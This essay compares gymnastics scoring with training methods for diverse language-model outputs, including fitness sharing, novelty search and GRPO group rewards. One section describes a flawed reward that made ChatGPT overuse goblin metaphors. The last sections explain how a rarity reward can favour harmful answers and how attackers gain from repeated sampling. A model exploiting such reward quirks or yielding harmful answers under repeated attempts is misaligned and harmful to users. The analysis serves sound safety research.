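Suppose one vault is worth 5.4 and another 5.0. A powerful gymnast expects deductions of 0.9 on the harder vault and 0.8 on the easier one, so she expects to score 0.3 higher with the harder vault. A less powerful gymnast expects deductions of 1.5 and 0.8, so she expects to score 0.3 higher with the easier one. Under the same rules, the two gymnasts maximize their scores by choosing different vaults.

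This may be why two LSU gymnasts performed a handspring vault when most of their teammates performed the Yurchenko 1.5. Gymnasts also have different aims. One may want a safe score for her team, while another may want a skill named after her in the code.

Training several policies doesn't recreate these differences if they all start from the same model and earn the same reward. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained five copies of a small model separately on math problems. They measured each copy's style by its use of Python code, mathematical notation, formatting and explicit checks of its own work. By the Vendi score, the five copies had about one style between them. They then gave each copy an extra incentive to move away from the styles of the others:

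| Model | Training | Correct on first attempt | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Separate | 42.3% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rewarded for differing | 41.3% | 1.85 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | Separate | 56.0% | 1.03 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | Rewarded for differing | 55.0% | 2.57 |

The extra variety lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but most of the variety was in presentation. For example, one Qwen3 copy added Python code to its solutions, and another wrote in bullet points. Together, the five copies solved no more problems than the separately trained copies did.

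The same method found better strategies in Seaquest, a submarine video game. The separately trained policies all stayed near the sea floor. Rewarding policies for playing in different places from one another pushed some into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best of these outscored every separately trained policy.

Another option is to treat one policy's repeated answers as the competitors. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses a majority vote to decide which answers to favor, then rewards unusual reasoning among answers on the same side of the vote. But the answers all come from one set of weights, so training on the common ones can make the rare ones disappear, whereas a gymnast can keep practicing a rare vault whatever her rivals do.

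### Is a large population enough?

Evolutionary algorithms are a cleaner test of whether having many competitors preserves variety. These programs score a population of candidate solutions, then combine and alter the better ones to produce the next generation. The same function scores every candidate, as if all gymnasts had the same body.

*Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) explains that a standard genetic algorithm converges on one solution even when several are good. This happens partly because selection can eliminate a good solution by chance, so a large population alone doesn't preserve variety.

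Fitness sharing changes the scoring to prevent this. John Holland introduced the idea, and David Goldberg and Jon Richardson developed it in 1987. It divides each candidate's score, or fitness, by roughly the number of similar candidates:

F′(i) = F(i) / Σ sh(d(i, j))

Here d is the distance between two candidates, and the sum runs over the whole population, including candidate i. The sharing function sh is 1 for identical candidates, falls as the distance grows, and reaches 0 at a chosen distance called the niche radius.

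Suppose there are 30 candidates and two good solutions. Solution A has a fitness of 10, B has a fitness of 5, and they are too far apart to share with each other:

| Candidates at A | Candidates at B | Shared fitness at A | Shared fitness at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 0.34 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Without sharing, A always has twice the fitness of B and tends to take over. With sharing, the population moves toward 20 candidates at A and 10 at B, where neither has an advantage. Inverse probability scaling divides in the same way, but counts identical answers instead of measuring distances.

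The result depends on the niche radius. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the method's major flaw. If the radius is three times the distance between A and B, and the sharing function falls linearly with distance, each candidate at A counts as two thirds of a copy of B. A lone candidate at B then has a shared fitness of 0.25, compared with 0.34 at A, so B dies out. If the radius is too small, near-copies keep their full fitness and crowd out real alternatives.

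Fitness sharing can also help when language models write the candidates. In *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026), language models wrote mathematical functions for testing optimization software, and sharing made the functions more varied, especially those by GPT-5 nano. But software could measure the distance between two functions from their numerical features, which is much harder with two stories.

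### Rewarding only novelty

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) went further and removed the original objective. In novelty search, a candidate's score is its average distance from the most similar behaviors in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. A robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 meters from its three nearest neighbors has a novelty of 2, while one that finishes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 meters away has a novelty of 0.2.

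Rewarding novelty can help when the obvious objective is misleading. A robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it, while one rewarded for reaching new places can gain reward by leaving. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did much better than pursuing the objective directly, in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

The archive also makes novelty search different from fitness sharing. Fitness sharing restores a solution's value when other candidates abandon it, whereas a behavior in the novelty search archive still counts as familiar even if no candidate uses it. That helps when exploring a maze, but is less useful for a chatbot that should keep several good jokes in use.

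Text may also be too open-ended for a search based on novelty alone. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) warns that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Far more of the possible new stories are bad than good. A developer could combine novelty with a measure of quality, which *BR-NS* (2021) describes as a way to keep the search to more useful candidates.

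### Does any sport score athletes this way?

Neither the gymnastics codes nor the figure skating rules lower a skill's value when many rivals perform it. Rankings depend on other athletes' marks, but the marks don't depend on how similar the performances are.

Breaking comes closer, since a dancer who copies the opponent can lose votes. But judges compare the dancer with that one opponent, not the whole field, and they have no formula for doing so.

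Fitness sharing would be hard to defend in a sport. Judges couldn't finalize a gymnast's score until everyone had competed, and a rival could lower it by copying her vault. Two identical performances on different days could also earn different scores. None of this is unfair to a language model's answers, so developers can still use fitness sharing.

### Small incentives and many samples

Suppose a gesture adds 0.01 to a gymnast's floor score on average, and the panel's typical error is 0.13. Even if she performed identically every time, she would need about 1,350 scored routines with the gesture and as many without it before the difference was twice its standard error. No gymnast competes that often, but each of Hedayatian and colleagues' policies trained on about 100,000 scored solutions. A small but consistent advantage can add up over that many samples even if nobody has noticed it.

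OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an incentive that nobody intended. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

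The habit of using creature metaphors also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI found many creature words in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which may have reinforced the habit. The company says it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, so this is better evidence that a habit can spread than that a tiny incentive can start one.

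Teams can also respond to small incentives, because coaches learn from many athletes at once. When the NCAA cut the Yurchenko full's value by 0.05, some teams changed their line-ups in the first season. The many samples that help a policy acquire a habit also help developers find its cause. OpenAI found the faulty reward by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. It then removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5, which had already started training, had the habit too.

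### Text has no table of elements

Gymnastics judges can start with an element's number when deciding whether two skills are the same, but people often disagree about whether two texts are. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* reports a user study in which 11 people judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Their agreement rate was 99% for questions with one correct answer, but only 74% for creative writing.

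Automatic measures also differed from the majority's judgments. The correlation was about 0.8 for embeddings, 0.65 for vocabulary and only 0.60 for NoveltyBench's classifier. Language models reached 0.90 or above when their instructions explained what kind of difference mattered for the task. The study used only 105 pairs of responses, all from GPT-4o.

In gymnastics, too, people had to decide which skills count as the same. The eight Tkatchevs in the women's code could be counted as eight skills or as one. Developers can make similar decisions for a narrow task, as Lanchantin and colleagues did when they counted different names, birthplaces and occupations.

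A chatbot gets requests of every kind, which makes it hard to decide which behaviors to compare. Novelty search has the same difficulty, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) reports that Lehman and Stanley accepted that someone must choose the behaviors by hand for each problem. That choice determines what kind of variety training produces. Hedayatian and colleagues measured code and formatting, so their policies learned to differ in those two ways.

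### Rankings and ranges of answers

A competition needs a ranking, while a chatbot's users may want one answer or several, depending on the request.

Encouraging variety on every task can therefore do harm. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* reports that, on questions with only one correct answer, general methods for increasing variety produced an average of about two different answers across five responses. When the prompt specified the kind of variety that suited the task, the three commercial models gave a single answer to these questions. On math problems, such prompts produced two or three different solution strategies.

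This works only if the model recognises the kind of request. The commercial models classified about 85% of requests correctly, compared with about 50% for the smaller open models.

Gymnastics does something similar on a small scale because its requirements depend on the apparatus. A vault is a single skill, while a floor exercise must include several kinds of movement. But a gymnast always knows which apparatus she is on.

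Ranking can also undermine a reward for variety during training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO makes the responses in a group compete with each other. Suppose a group has two responses, each with a quality of 0.8, and the reward is quality times (1 + 2 × difference). If the responses are completely different, each gets 2.4. If they are identical, each gets 0.8. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves both responses with zero in either case, so the policy learns nothing from the variety bonus.

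In a group of K responses, GRPO's expected update is proportional to the one for this quantity:

own reward − (effect on the other responses' rewards) / (K − 1)

To maximize the group's total reward, training should add each response's full effect on the other responses' rewards instead of subtracting part of it. For a simple bonus based on pairs of responses, GRPO keeps only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of the intended incentive, where K is the number of responses in the group. That is zero with two responses, a third with four and three sevenths with eight.

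Gao and colleagues' alternative to GRPO, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. They tested both methods on survey questions, where the model was meant to give each answer as often as people do. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

The problem is less serious in larger groups, where developers can compensate with a bigger bonus. For rewards that multiply quality by diversity, GRPO at its best setting averaged 96% of the best possible result in groups of eight responses, but only 11% in groups of two. This may help explain why DARLING worked despite using GRPO.

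### Dangerous skills and harmful answers

Some skills are rare because they are dangerous. In the Thomas salto, a gymnast does one and a half backward saltos with one and a half twists and lands in a roll, so a small mistake can put her on her head or neck. The Soviet gymnast Elena Mukhina was paralyzed while practicing it in 1980. FIG now bans it, along with skills that involve standing on the uneven bars, such as the Korbut flip.

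FIG can also discourage a skill by giving it a low value. In 2019 it rated Simone Biles's double-twisting double salto off the beam lower than she and her federation thought it deserved, and cited safety as one consideration.

Bans are easier to enforce in gymnastics than in text, because judges can recognise a banned skill such as the Thomas salto, but a model can word the same harmful instructions in countless ways. Gymnasts also have their own reasons to avoid injury, whereas training doesn't discourage a model from giving answers that hurt people unless the reward reflects the harm.

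A reward for rarity can make this worse. Suppose 40 responses give the same good answer, which scores 1.0, and one gives a harmful answer that should score zero. With fitness sharing, each good response earns 1/40, or 0.025. If the reward model mistakenly gives the harmful response 0.05, it earns twice as much as each good one. A developer would need to filter out harmful answers before calculating the reward for rarity, and would still depend on the filter recognising them.

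### Does training for variety make models less safe or accurate?

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that outputs should be similar for safety but varied for creative use. Similar outputs seem right for refusing dangerous requests, but uniformity has drawbacks too. The paper cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalize African American English.

The most direct test comes from Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They changed fine-tuning to put more weight on patterns the model finds unlikely and to keep it from becoming too confident. They called this method TOFU and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with λ-PR, an earlier method for increasing variety. These are the results for Mistral-12B on short stories, where less overlap in wording means more variety:

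| Training | Overlap in wording (0–100) | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 |

TOFU restored most of the variety in wording with little loss of quality, but λ-PR increased variety so much that the stories were worse than those the model wrote before fine-tuning. On tests of factual knowledge, TOFU did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and λ-PR did worse.

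The drawback is clearer in mathematics. With TOFU, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of school-level problems in at least one of several attempts, up from 81.7%. But its average success rate on a single attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, which is worse for someone who asks only once. The single-attempt rate fell much less for the other two math models.

To test safety, Klypa and Cherednichenko measured how often models answered malicious requests instead of refusing. Among models that already had safety training, TOFU didn't increase this rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The models without such training already answered so many of these requests that they had little room to get worse. These results cover only supervised fine-tuning, and rewards for rare answers could have different effects.

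The average rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 independent attempts. Variety makes a model more likely to solve a hard math problem at least once in many attempts, and it could also make an attacker more likely to get a harmful answer.
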